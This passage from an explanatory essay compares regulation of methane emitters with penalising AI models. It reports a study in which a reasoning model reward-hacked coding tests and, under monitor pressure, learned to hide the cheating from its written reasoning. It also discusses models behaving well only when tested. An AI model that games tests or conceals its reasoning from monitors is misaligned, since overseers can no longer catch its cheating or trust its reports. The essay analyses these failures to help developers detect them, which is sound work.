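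Some governments are moving to weaken penalties. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the EPA was preparing to eliminate penalties for super-emitters, while the European Commission had proposed delaying its methane rules by a year and letting countries suspend penalties. In the same month, Carbon Mapper's second satellite, Tanager-2, confirmed a Texas plume that Tanager-1 had found two days earlier. In the deterrence condition, the probability of detection (p) is rising while the penalty (F) is falling. If F is zero, even certain detection won't deter an emitter who cares only about fines.

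Companies sometimes act without the threat of a fine, perhaps to save gas they can sell or to avoid bad publicity. Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices to American companies in 2026, and about half of the companies responded, though replying isn't the same as making a repair. Still, the record of the UN alerts is good evidence that detection alone often changes little.

### Penalising what a model writes

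Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have a second model read it for signs of cheating. The reasoning provides a second signal alongside test results, and can reveal that a model intends to bypass a test even when its final program looks ordinary.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor one of the company's stronger reasoning models. During training on programming tasks, that model had learned reward hacks such as ending the program early so that the tests never ran. GPT-4o caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

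The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so the model lost reward if its reasoning revealed cheating. A little of this training helped, but with more, the model kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped revealing it in its reasoning, and the monitor could no longer catch most of the cheating. The paper recommends against applying strong training pressure directly to written reasoning, even though this means giving up some improvement in behaviour.

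The deterrence condition helps to explain why the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Suppose a shortcut earns a model 1 extra point of reward, and the penalty for a detected shortcut is 5 points. The monitor catches 90% of shortcuts that the model mentions and 5% of those it does not. The average gain from each is:

mentioned: 1 − 0.90 × 5 = −3.5

not mentioned: 1 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.75

Training would make open shortcuts rarer and silent ones more common, even if the model had no plan to deceive. To deter all cheating, the penalty has to be large enough to deter the method that is hardest to detect. Here it would have to exceed 20 points, or about 33 if the monitor also wrongly flagged 2% of honest work (1/(0.05 − 0.02)). With a 33-point penalty, honest answers would lose about two-thirds of a point on average, and the model might learn to write bland reasoning that never triggers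 the monitor.

Despite this experiment's result, developers can still penalise reward hacking that they find in the program itself, for instance through hidden tests, and leave the reasoning alone. This is safer than penalising the reasoning, but it still carries some risk, because a model that learns to produce innocent-looking programs may also learn to write innocent-looking reasoning.

### Where polluters and models differ

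A company may run its scrubber to avoid a penalty it has never received, because its managers can read the law and estimate their chance of being caught. A regulator can therefore rely on rare inspections and large fines. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes a model mainly by scoring what it has actually done. If a model cheats in one attempt in 1,000 and the monitor catches 1% of those cases, training will apply the penalty only once in 100,000 attempts. Raising the penalty makes that correction larger but no more frequent. The contrast isn't absolute, because a model may also take account of rules it has read about.

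Training can also have a more lasting effect than a fine. The audit firms in Gujarat reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at other plants, so their behaviour depended on the incentives they faced at each plant. Training changes the model itself, and the developer then uses that same model everywhere. A model that has learned to do honest work may keep doing it when nobody is checking, but one that has learned to keep quiet about shortcuts may continue that too. Turning off the penalty will not by itself restore the old behaviour.

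Unlike environmental regulators, developers can test the same model repeatedly on tasks where they already know the answer. Regulators can test a satellite with a controlled methane release, but they can't rerun a factory's year to see how often its managers cheat. A developer can give 300 copies of a model a task with a planted shortcut. If none takes it, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate on such tasks is below 1% (0.99^300 is about 0.05). The developer can also plant known cheating in front of a monitor to measure p and q instead of guessing them.

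The 1% figure applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that can tell tests from ordinary work might behave well only in tests, much as the air around some American monitors was cleaner on the days the monitors ran. Developers therefore need planted cases that closely resemble real work, and must replace those cases before they leak into training data.

Repeated testing also creates a problem of its own. Suppose developers never train on a held-out check but discard every model that fails it. The check catches 90% of models that game their reward and passes every honest one. If half of all training runs produce a gaming model, about 9% of the models that pass will be gaming:

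(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

If 90% of runs produce a gaming model, the share rises to 47%. A pass after a long series of failures is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, because the failures suggest that the training method usually produces gaming models. The developer should try to fix the method instead of rerunning it until a model passes.

Choosing the version with the highest score causes a similar error. Suppose 100 versions of a model are equally good, and each version's score on the check has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average, even though no version was trained on the check or did anything to influence it.

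This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training. Picking one version out of 100 conveys at most 6.6 bits of information about the check (log₂ 100), whereas training can use millions of scores. But the pressure builds up as developers adjust their data and methods, consult the same check and keep whatever does best, so the check gradually becomes a target. They can slow this by consulting it rarely and recording every attempt, including failures. They can also reserve a separate check for the final decision and replace it once they have used it to choose between models.
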